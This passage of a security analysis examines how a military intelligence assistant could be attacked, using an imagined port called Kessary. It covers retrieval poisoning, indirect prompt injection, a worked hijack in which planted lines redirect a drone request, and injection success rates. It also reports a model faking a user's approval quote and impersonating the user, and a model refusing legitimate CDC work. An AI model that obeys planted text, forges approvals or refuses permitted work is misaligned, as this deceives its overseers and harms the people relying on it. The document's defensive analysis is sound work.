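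The government's reading of the ban is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, according to the Justice Department, the designation Lin later struck down would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. A subverted model could plant a flaw in that software. The Pentagon could separately forbid contractors from using Claude this way.

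Reliability is a fair concern even when nobody is hostile. In 2025 Claude refused some legitimate requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. A similar refusal during a landing could do as much harm as sabotage, but it would need a different remedy.

| Event | Is the supplier a threat actor? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier secretly alters a model or an update | Yes; no public case in military AI | Independent tests, comparison with another company's model |
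| Outsiders tamper with a supplier's product, as with LiteLLM | No, the outsiders are | Checking updates and delaying them |
| A supplier openly refuses certain uses, as Anthropic did | No; it is a dependency | Clear contracts, a second supplier |
| A model refuses legitimate work, as at the CDC | No; it is a fault | Tests on the real task before deployment |

### Models that can be replaced

Within hours of Trump's order, US forces reportedly used Claude in the opening strikes on Iran. The six-month transition allowed this, but the episode also illustrates how hard it is to remove a model from work that depends on it, even when the customer wants it gone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic by 10 September, more than six months after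 the order. Vincent reported that the department expected to move the rest by October.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes several ways a supplier can shape military decisions without ill intent. The supplier can write its own usage rules into the model, change the model's behaviour in an update, or gain bargaining power because it could withdraw. The customer may be unable to see why a model refused a request, and staff may gradually come to expect only what one company's product does well. The paper proposes designing systems so that any model can be swapped out.

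Wei and Shu propose that the state own everything around the model. Its software would record where data came from, choose which model handles a task, apply the military's rules, require human approval for serious actions and keep the logs. Models would only supply analysis, in a common format that the rest of the system could read whichever company made the model. As a test, Wei and Shu suggest buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

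The proposal is sensible, but Wei and Shu did not build or test such a system, and a common format solves only part of the problem. If the Kessary headquarters changed models the week before the landing, the new model might weigh the same conflicting reports differently or handle the agent's tools badly. The headquarters would need to have already tested the spare model on its own questions and let analysts practise with it. Each additional supplier also gives attackers more ways in through its staff, libraries and training data.

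A second model gives some protection against poisoning, but less than it seems, because two companies that train on the same public web pages may both have learned from the same 250 poisoned documents. If an attacker has poisoned only one model, an analyst who asks both the same question could get different answers, but would need time to find out which is wrong.

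## Corrupting what a retrieval system reads

Sound models from two honest companies will still give the same wrong answer about Kessary if both read the same false article. Planting that article is also quicker than poisoning a model's training data because the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a new model. The article can affect answers as soon as the ingestion software indexes it.

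### What a planted passage has to do

The search ranks passages by comparing the question's list of numbers, *q*, with each passage's list, *t*. A common measure of how alike they are is cosine similarity:

score = (*q* · *t*) / (|*q*| × |*t*|)

The top half multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The bottom half cancels out the lengths of the two lists, so only their direction counts. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question about Kessary is (0.6, 0.8), a planted article is (0.8, 0.6) and a notice from the port authority is (1, 0). All three have a length of 1, so the bottom half equals 1. The article scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the notice scores 0.6, so the article ranks higher. The score does not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

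According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a planted passage must meet two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, it must score high enough to be among the few passages the system fetches. Under the generation condition, it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. If an analyst asked about the cranes at a harbour, a page that only repeated the question would score almost perfectly but give the model no answer to pass on. A long history of the harbour with one false line about the cranes might mislead a model that read it, but the search would probably never fetch it.

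How often an attack gets planted text retrieved is a poor guide to how often it changes the system's answers. In tests reported in *ToxicRAG* (2026), older attacks often put more planted text at the top of the results than the new attack did, but the new attack changed more answers in most cases. Defenders who only track how often suspicious pages appear in searches could therefore misjudge which pages do harm.

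### How often it works

Zou and colleagues planted five texts in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones for each question whose answer they wanted to change. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of those questions. The simulated attacker could not see the collection, the search software or the model, but knew the exact questions, which a real attacker would often have to guess.

Later tests produced lower figures and help to explain the high one. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against 100 questions on a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and retrieved five passages at a time. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on their own selection of questions from the same public dataset. They thought the lower figure was probably due to differences in the language model.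 They then added more correct texts on each subject, in two stages, and repeated the attacks. The table also includes CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that was designed to need only one planted text per question.

| Collection | Planted share of fetched passages (PoisonedRAG) | PoisonedRAG success | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG success |
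|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 27% | 88% |
| More correct texts | 48% | 11% | 65% | 50% |
| Many more correct texts | 19% | 3% | 89% | 20% |

In the original collection, most questions retrieved only one correct text, so the planted ones had almost no competition. This is the best available measurement of how much a data void helps an attacker. It also suggests that collecting more good material on the subjects that matter would help defend against these attacks. That defence has limits, since CorruptRAG still succeeded half the time after the first batch of correct texts was added. Few people write about Kessary, so a collection covering it probably has as little correct material as the original one, or less.

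Planted text can also stop a system from answering. One jamming attack made the model refuse 85 per cent of the targeted questions, but only 3 per cent once the first batch of correct texts was in place.

Zhang and colleagues compared ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found all of them vulnerable, though Claude was far less so than the rest. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the percentages are a poor guide to how vulnerable today's assistants are. But the Global Disinformation Index still found the weakness in October, when it asked current chatbots about subjects covered mainly by pro-Kremlin sites.

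Intelligence reports can mislead a model even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and other models on reports about hackers and their tools. Conflicting reports contributed to failures by general-purpose models in about 25 per cent of cases, and over-represented sources did so in about 8 per cent. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) attributes part of the problem to reports that often mention groups and attacks other than the one in question. A wrong answer about Kessary is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and investigators would have to examine the passages the system used to produce it.

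### Data corruption as a military strategy

Bresnick and Probasco argue that using AI to analyze large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, with serious consequences for civilians who use the same data. A false report that Kessary is open could also send a relief ship there.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, explains why planting documents for a retrieval system to collect appeals to attackers. A cyberattack usually needs access to a protected system, and propaganda needs people to read it. A planted document needs neither, because the victim's own software collects it and an analyst may see only the summary. Planting documents is often cheap, while finding and repairing the damage is expensive for defenders.

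An outside attacker has real incentives to plant false material but would struggle to control the result. The effect of an article about Kessary is harder to check than that of bombing a bridge, which a general can photograph afterwards. The attacker doesn't know whether anyone at the headquarters has asked about the port, what else the search fetched or what the assistant answered. Planning a battle around a false belief that the enemy may not hold would be reckless, so outside poisoning seems better suited to supporting a wider deception, or to causing general confusion, than to serving as the main plan. That changes if the attacker can read the analysts' queries, because it can see which questions to target and whether the corruption worked. A spy service that has so far only read the assistant's logs may therefore already have most of what it needs to mislead the assistant.

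### How decoys end up as text

A physical decoy can also put false information into a retrieval system's corpus. Suppose the enemy puts three dummy cranes on the quay at Kessary. A satellite photographs them, an image-recognition model detects them, and the software files the text "Three gantry cranes, east quay, high confidence," correctly labeled with the satellite operator as its source. When the analyst asks about heavy cargo, the search returns this line along with the news stories. The cranes cast odd shadows that could reveal they are fake, but the analyst may never see the photograph.

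False signals can enter the system the same way. A fake ship transponder might be recorded as "two bulk carriers berthed at 06:00", and a heater in an empty warehouse as "generator running". The decoys that fooled the targeting software at Zhurihe wasted shells that night, but in a headquarters with a retrieval system they could also leave false records that turn up in searches for months.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College study, opens with an imagined case in which sensors detect armoured vehicles in an odd formation. The staff suspect a feint or a hidden high-value target, and the model searches intelligence and operational reports for a precedent. This is a sensible check if the reports are independent of the deception. But if the enemy arranged the vehicles and also planted one of the reports, the check will make the false picture more convincing.

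Observing a reported target from another position helps against some kinds of false data. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated a surveillance team of unmanned ground vehicles in which an attacker had taken over some vehicles and used them to send false reports. When one vehicle reported a target, its neighbours went to look from other angles. The system also set test tasks with known answers to expose compromised members. Under heavy attack the team still completed most of its missions, though the paper gives the success rate as about 80 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another.

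If a hacked vehicle reports a crane that isn't there, a second vehicle will expose the false report. But the second vehicle may be fooled by a wooden decoy that looks like a crane from every side. To detect the decoy, the headquarters needs a different kind of sensor, such as radar, or a person on the quay.

### Labels, separate stores and filters

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts defences by where they act. Some control what enters the store, some filter the fetched passages, and others limit how those passages can affect the answer. A fourth group restricts who may retrieve what, which protects secrets but does little to keep false material out.

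Provenance labels make it much easier to remove bad material, because one search finds everything from a discredited source. But a label only records where material came from, so it can be accurate even when the material is false. The dummy cranes have an accurate label, and so would a false story that a hacker inserted into a genuine local newspaper with an editor's password. An intruder at the ingestion stage could also change the labels themselves.

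**Separate stores** keep open-web pages apart from partner reports and classified holdings. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes an unbuilt assistant for Brazil's armed forces in which less trusted material cannot change how the agent treats authenticated sources. At Kessary, such a system could answer from partner reports first and show the web stories in a separate box. The separation fails when people carry claims from one store to the other. If the partner's liaison officer reads the false article and mentions it in a report, the claim enters the trusted store under the officer's name. It would therefore be worth keeping any web address from the report in the label.

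**Filters** try to remove planted passages before the model reads them. Some look for odd wording, which hardly works against fluent text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one such filter reduced the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 62 to 60 per cent. TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and has the model resolve conflicts between them, reduced it to 5 per cent, with 68 per cent of answers correct.

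Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that results like these can leave out a lot. They ran the same questions with and without planted passages, and with and without each defence, mainly on an older Llama model. One detector, which looks for unusual search scores, caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when each question had one planted passage, but none when each had five, enough to fill every retrieval slot. Presumably it needs some normal passages to compare the planted ones with.

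Defences can also cause errors. In one test of 100 questions, Dahal and Xiong read the answers that TrustRAG had changed and found that it had stopped the attacker's answer in 16 cases but produced it in 6 where the undefended system had not. Simply telling the model to be careful about unreliable evidence raised the number of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim from 35 to 61. A headquarters that added such a warning to its assistant without testing it might wrongly believe it had made the system safer.

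They also designed a test in which the model reaches the false answer only by combining the planted passage with a genuine one. For example, a real notice might state that Kessary will take heavy cargo once the dredger leaves, and a planted item might report that the dredger left on Tuesday. A filter that judged each passage separately would be unlikely to flag either.

### Counting origins instead of passages

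Suppose the Kessary assistant fetches ten passages. Four come from outlets that did their own reporting, and they report that the port is closed. The other six report that it is open, but they all come from websites that one planted network runs under different names.

| Passages | Answer | Votes by passage | Votes by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six from one planted network | Open | 6 | 1 |
| Four from independent outlets | Closed | 4 | 4 |

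If the assistant counts passages, it gives the false answer by 6 to 4, but if it counts origins, it gives the true one by 4 to 1. To count origins, it has to detect that the six sites have the same origin, perhaps from the nearly identical text they publish within minutes of each other or from a shared hosting account.

Meng and colleagues recommend something similar for cyber threat reports: removing near-duplicates, requiring several different publishers, and having the model describe a disagreement when the evidence doesn't settle it. For general-purpose models, their changes to the retrieval stage alone cut failures caused by over-represented sources from 7.7 to about 2.2 per cent. Nobody was trying to fool the system in those tests, so the gain against a real opponent could be smaller.

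Counting origins can also go wrong with honest sources. If all four outlets had rewritten the same news agency story, the real count would be 1 to 1. A simple count also treats a blogger the same as a liaison officer who walked along the quay that morning, so a headquarters would want to give some origins more weight.

The method fails completely in a data void, such as when no independent outlet covers Kessary any more. The search fetches ten passages, but the four that don't come from the network are old pages about the harbour's construction, so the count is 1 to 0 for the false answer. The headquarters could require at least two origins to agree, and the assistant would then report that it doesn't know. That is the right answer, but it would still help an attacker who only wanted to delay the landing.

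A patient attacker could also get past the two-origin rule. If it had spent years running three sites with separate owners, writers and hosting, the count would be 3 to 0 in favor of the false answer, and an analyst would see what looked like solid corroboration. The rule would then make the false answer more persuasive than it would have been without the rule. When the assistant finds few origins on an important question, the headquarters should treat that as a reason to collect its own evidence, for example by sending a drone with more than one type of sensor.

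**Certified aggregation** comes with a mathematical guarantee. RobustRAG has the model answer from small groups of passages separately and then combines the answers, so that one bad passage can't affect how the model reads the others. ReliabilityRAG looks for a set of passages that don't contradict each other and favours the more reliable ones. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that both guarantees hold only if the amount of corrupt material is limited.

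A simplified version shows why. If the model answers from each of ten passages separately and the majority wins, four planted passages can never outvote six honest ones that agree, but six planted passages can outvote the other four. The Kessary search fetched six planted passages. The headquarters can't work out from the mathematics how many to expect, so someone has to estimate the number from the profiles of likely attackers. One student with a website might get a single page into the results, while an operation the size of the Pravda network could fill all ten places.

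In Zhang and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62 to 31 per cent, but only 43 per cent of RobustRAG's answers were correct. Planted passages filled nearly every place in the search results, far more than any useful limit would allow.

### Whether the analyst would notice

All of these experiments measure only the model's answer. The 97 per cent in the PoisonedRAG study is the rate at which an attack changed a model's output, but an alert analyst might have rejected many of those answers.

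Analysts may well miss some of them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that officers who work with AI come to defer to it and lose the practice that good judgement depends on. They add that when everyone uses the same models, fewer people would notice what the models miss. Even a sceptical officer would find some outputs hard to check. Sensor data can show whether a model has correctly identified a tank, but there is no equivalent check for a claim about what the enemy intends to do. In such cases, Pfaff writes, trust depends almost entirely on how well the output matches the user's experience.

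An attacker could exploit this by planting the answer the staff already expect. Officers who have spent a month planning a landing at Kessary want the port to be open, so they will probably look harder at a report that it is closed than at one that it is open.

Checking the assistant's answer may not help if the check leads back to the same material. Hershkovitz points out that people and AI systems now draw on many of the same sources, such as Wikipedia. An analyst who doubted the answer and searched the web could find the same planted article and take it as confirmation.

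These arguments don't give a rate at which officers accept wrong advice, but a headquarters could measure its own. Wan and colleagues' simulated team gave its human analyst some images with known answers to detect whether the analyst had been compromised, and the same method would work for over-reliance. In an exercise, instructors could give analysts 40 assistant answers, 10 of them false, and count how many of the false ones reached the commander's briefing. A second group should answer the same questions without the assistant, because analysts also make mistakes on their own. Some of the true answers should look surprising, or the staff may learn to reject everything. Hershkovitz recommends similar war games, in which the AI gives plausible but unreliable answers.

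### Which actors can use this route

The main difference between the attackers is what they can reach. No public case shows any of them corrupting a military retrieval system.

| Access | Who plausibly has it | What it allows | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on the open web | Russia, Iran, China, armed groups that hire an agency | Adding false passages on little-covered subjects | Russian and Iranian material observed online; use against military AI inferred |
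| Control of a genuine news site | State hackers, capable hacktivists | Changing a story on a site with a good record | False stories on hacked news sites observed, as at the Qatar News Agency in 2017; use against military AI inferred |
| Control of what sensors see | China, Russia, armed groups that hold the ground | Putting decoys into trusted sensor reports | Chinese exercises and Russian deception practice; entry into a corpus inferred |
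| A partner country's network | China, Russia | Altering reports that carry a partner's authority | Theft from governments observed, alteration inferred |
| Permission to edit the corpus | Recruited or aggrieved staff, contractors, impostors | Deleting true passages and changing labels | One North Korean impostor hired for a military AI project and removed before starting |

Russia is the most likely to plant false text, since it already produces so much of it and has the most reason to mislead Ukraine and its allies. Judging by its published plans, China is more likely to target sensors. Iran could use its fake footage in the first hours after a strike. North Korea has come closest to placing an insider, though its known schemes were meant to make money.

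The access at the bottom of the table is the hardest to get and the most damaging, because counting origins won't help if someone has deleted the genuine ones. But an attacker doesn't always need that access. If the state that holds Kessary was behind the news article, the cranes and an official statement that the port had reopened, an assistant that identified origins by publisher and sensor would count three. Analysts need the state's profile to know that they should count only one.

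## Turning an agent against its user through the material it reads

A false article about Kessary can change what the assistant tells an analyst. With indirect prompt injection, an attacker can also redirect the assistant's database queries and its requests for drone flights by hiding instructions in a document it reads. The document doesn't have to contain any false statements about the port, so checking its facts against other sources may not expose the attack.

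### Why a model mistakes evidence for orders

Most software keeps commands and data apart. If a clerk enters a ship named *Delete All Records* in a well-built database form, the program simply stores the name as data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the headquarters' standing instructions, the analyst's question and the fetched passages as one sequence of text and predicts what should come next from the whole sequence.

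Developers put markers around each part of the input and train the model to give the standing instructions more weight than the passages it reads. This helps, but the markers are in the same sequence as the text they separate, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned rather than enforced by the software. The model may treat a passage as a standing instruction if it looks enough like one.

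A flat ban on obeying fetched text would also stop the agent from doing useful work. An analyst may ask it to follow a checklist in an attached file or to answer each question in a partner's message, so the model has to judge from context which instructions to follow. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI compared the problem to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

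### Theft through a single email

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three things that together make it easy to steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. According to Willison (2025), this kind of theft had already worked against a dozen products that combined them. Removing any one of the three prevents it, because the agent then has no private data to leak, receives no hostile instructions, or cannot send the data out.

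The Kessary assistant has all three: it reads classified holdings, it reads open web pages, and its web searches leave the headquarters. An injected instruction could make it copy a line from a classified report into its search terms, where anyone watching the searches would see it.

An attacker may need to send only one email, as shown by EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can draw on a company's emails and files. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee a crafted email, even if the employee never clicked on anything. Instructions in the email made Copilot gather private data and put it into a web address that led to the attacker's server. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past several defences in turn, including a Microsoft filter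 built to catch such emails.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the method works on a real product, but it doesn't help identify who would use it.

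### A hijack at the Kessary headquarters

Blocking an agent's outbound channels protects secrets but does not prevent sabotage, which requires only hostile text and an agent with permission to act. Suppose the state that holds Kessary is unloading air-defence missiles on the east quay and has broken into a partner country's network. The partner's liaison officer writes an accurate report about the harbour. The intruder adds a few lines to an attachment, worded like routine guidance on filling in collection requests for that stretch of coast.

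The ingestion software correctly labels the report as coming from a partner. When the analyst asks about heavy cargo, the search fetches the altered passage because it is about Kessary. The agent decides to get a picture of the port and drafts a request for a drone flight. It follows the planted guidance and enters the position of the west quay, where nothing is happening. It then summarises the evidence fairly for the analyst and mentions that a flight request is waiting for approval.

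The approving officer sees a correctly completed form for the right port and signs it. The drone photographs an empty quay, and the image-recognition software files the result as "no cargo activity". The headquarters now has a genuine picture from its own drone that supports the wrong conclusion, and later searches will retrieve it.

The intruder would have to know that the headquarters uses an agent, that the agent drafts these requests, and roughly how the form describes a location. The intruder could learn all of this from the assistant's logs or from a talkative contractor.

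### How often injections succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in indirect prompt injection with AI developers and British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In seven others, the harmful action was enough. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

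Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its final answer met the requirement to hide the attack in only roughly half of those cases. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery would therefore succeed more often than the headline figures suggest. In other ways the competition was easier than a real attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange with the agent.

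Those models are now old. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and built a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 of these attacks across 37 scenarios. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2 per cent against the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Against most other companies' models, they succeeded between 24 and 53 per cent of the time.

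Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, though Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models also had their standard filters for dangerous content on, while the rivals' public versions may or may not have had extra protection. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a headquarters could probably reduce its risk more by changing models than by rewording its standing instructions.

OpenAI's own tests show that attacks hidden in outside material are harder to stop than attacks typed into the chat. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that in August, direct attacks by the company's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time, while attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figure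 for the next model, which implies a failure rate of 2.87 per cent.

A very low score may also reflect the attacks used in a particular test. PromptArmor, which sells protection for AI systems, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. None of these tests involved a military agent.

### What patience adds

A success rate of 1 per cent per attempt sounds safe until someone tries repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, the chance that all of the first 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

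1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

After 300 attempts, it is 95 per cent. An intelligence service that can add text to a partner's reports for a year could easily make that many attempts.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The table compares the formula with measured results. These include results from a test of an agent that controls a computer screen, which VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February safety report for Claude Opus 4.6.

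| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The measured figures are lower, presumably because attacks almost always fail on some tasks and succeed quickly on others. The formula therefore somewhat overstates the risk to defenders, but repeated attempts still raised the success rate from 17.8 to 78.6 per cent. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. The type of task mattered even more, since all 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment.

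Failed attempts also give defenders a chance to catch the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 2 per cent chance that somebody notices it and closes the route. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then about one in three, however long it is willing to wait. If the chance of being noticed rises to 10 per cent, the attacker's chance falls to about 9 per cent. A headquarters gives up this advantage if it blocks suspicious text without telling the partner it came from.

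An attacker can avoid visible failures by practising on another model first. In the competition, attacks transferred much better from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. A state that practises only on an open-weight model may therefore learn little about how to hijack a strong one. But if the headquarters runs an older or weaker model on its isolated network, attacks developed against the best commercial models will probably work there too.

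### Memory, tools and other agents

Many agents save notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If an injected instruction causes the agent to save a false note about how to draft requests for Kessary, the note will affect later sessions, even when other documents are open. Deleting the partner's report would not remove the note. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, one of them through poisoned memory. After a suspected hijack, the headquarters should search the agent's memory as well as the corpus. Searching the memory is only possible if each note has a record of the document that prompted it.

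Tools bring in text too. The shipping database the agent consults may have a free-text remarks field that a port agent or ship's captain can fill in. The competition hid attacks in similar places, the message and review fields of ordinary database results. An agent also reads a description of what each tool does, so whoever maintains a shared tool can change how every agent uses it.

Some systems divide the work among several agents. One might read the web and pass a summary to a second, which drafts the collection requests. The second agent never reads the hostile page, but it may give the summary more weight than it would have given the page itself. Braga and colleagues, who proposed an agent system for Brazil's armed forces, cite tests in which attacks on communicating agents succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time when the systems lacked adequate safeguards. They recommend checking each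 agent's identity before any exchange. That would stop an impostor, but not a genuine agent that has been hijacked.

### What defences do and what they cost

**Training** gives the model examples of documents that contain instructions and rewards answers that ignore those instructions. It takes none of the analyst's time. Meta trained its SecAlign-70B model specifically to ignore such instructions, yet the Claude and GPT models in the competition were more robust. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used its injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red. That result is weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker using different methods.

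*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times, so a headquarters buying a model should ask both how many attacks it was trained on and how varied they were.

**Scanning and blocking** adds software around the model. One part scans whatever the agent is about to read for injected instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic tested both on agents that use a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded without the safeguards and none succeeded with them.

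Coding agents did much worse against an automated attacker that had trained on the same tasks used in the test. Scanning cut the attacker's success rate by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in most tasks. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions. A separate filter for hacking content had sent many requests to an older model, and before scanning was added, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through that model. A headquarters should therefore test every model that might answer, including the backup.

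**Separating privileges by data type** limits what can pass from untrusted text to the agent. At Kessary, a model with no tools would read the partner's report and fill in a form with three fields: whether the port is open (yes, no or unknown), the berth number (1 to 12) and the date. The agent with the tools would see only the form. These fields can't hold an instruction, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

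A hijacked reader could still enter the wrong berth, which would send the drone to the wrong quay. To prevent that, the software should take the location from the analyst's question, not from the report. The form also loses any information it has no field for, such as a note from the liaison officer that a dredger would block the channel until Tuesday. Somebody has to design a form for every kind of task, which is practical for routine flight requests but hardly possible for open-ended analysis.

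**Minimal permissions** limit what a hijacked agent can do. The agent in the Kessary example needs to read reports, query one database and draft a request, but it does not need to submit the request or search the web while classified passages are open. The software could also withdraw tools during a session, so that an agent could no longer send anything out after reading an open web page. Analysts would then have to split some jobs into two sessions. Braga and colleagues would give each specialised agent only the tools for its role, with the most freedom for administrative work on non-sensitive data. They do not measure how much these limits would slow a staff down.

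**Human approval** works best for a few consequential actions. If a headquarters required it for 600 database queries a day, at 20 seconds each, somebody would spend more than three hours a day approving queries and would soon stop reading them. Braga and colleagues suggest measuring how long approvals take and how often people overrule the agent. A headquarters could also add false requests to an exercise and count how many people approve.

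The information shown to the approver matters as much as the approval itself. In the Kessary hijack, the officer saw a tidy form and no reason to doubt it. A map of the requested flight next to the analyst's original question would have given the officer a better chance of noticing that the drone was going to the wrong quay. The software should draw the map directly from the flight request, because a hijacked agent's summary may hide the change.

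### Hijacked, or misbehaving on its own

An agent can also exceed its orders when nobody has attacked it. While monitoring its own staff's use of its models, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation of approval that the user had never written. In another, a helper agent refused a task because a message from a fellow agent did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new helper and claimed to be the user, but another safeguard blocked the attempt.

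If the Kessary agent invented an officer's approval for a flight, the log might look much like the log of a hijack. Investigators who mistook the invention for a hijack would add a false entry to the profile of the state that holds Kessary and leave the agent's fault in place, while those who made the opposite mistake would leave an intruder in the partner's network. Approvals should come from a login that the agent cannot use, because an attacker or an agent can easily produce text that appears to come from a person.

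To tell the two apart, investigators need an exact copy of everything the agent read before it acted, including its memory and the results from its tools. They can then repeat the task with and without the suspect document. One repetition proves little, because Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model, though on the Claude and GPT models they worked at least half the time. If an attack worked 50 per cent of the time, five repetitions would have about a 97 per cent chance of reproducing the hijack at least once.

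If the agent repeatedly alters the request when it has the document and never when it doesn't, it was probably hijacked. If it never alters the request again, the cause remains unknown, since misbehaviour this rare would probably not recur in a few dozen runs. A clean test record does not settle the cause either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

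### Who could use this route

China and Russia are the best placed to hijack a headquarters' agent. Both have stolen information from governments for years, so either might get into a partner's reports, and both have the patience to learn how the agent works before attacking it. Actors linked to both countries run AI agents in their own operations. It is an inference that either would use this access to plant instructions, and a spy service that can already read the analysts' questions might not want to risk planting them before a crisis.

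Iran could put hostile text on web pages that an agent reads, but little public evidence suggests that it could alter a partner's classified reports. A North Korean worker hired by a contractor might be able to change a tool's description, though the known workers mostly wanted wages. Armed groups could pay for web pages but would struggle to find out what the agent can do.

The evidence of injection already in use is strongest for criminals, who have used it to steal AI keys from companies. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way. Like their other methods, this mainly endangers agents on the open internet. Ready-made tools could also let independent hacktivists try injection.

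Nobody has publicly reported a hijacked military agent. A recruited administrator who can edit the agent's standing instructions would have little need for injection.

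## Turning profiles into defensive priorities

The Kessary assistant faces threats from an administrator who can edit the agent's instructions, a spy in a partner's network and a propagandist with a website. Its defenders have a limited number of engineers, and those working on the agent's permissions can't work on the corpus at the same time. Profiles should help the defenders choose between these tasks, but they provide only some of the numbers needed for that choice, including the least certain ones.

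### Expected loss

A common rule is to estimate the harm that each kind of attack will probably do in a year, add it all up, and buy the protection that lowers the total most:

expected loss = sum, over all actors and routes, of (chance of an attempt × chance of success × harm)

The chance of success accounts for the chance that the attacker never reaches the system. The figures below are invented and cover one year. Harm is scored from 0 to 10, where 10 is a landing planned on a false belief about the port.

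| Actor and route | Attempt | Success | Harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state plants web articles | 60% | 20% | 10 | 1.20 |
| Clerk deletes accurate reports | 2% | 80% | 10 | 0.16 |
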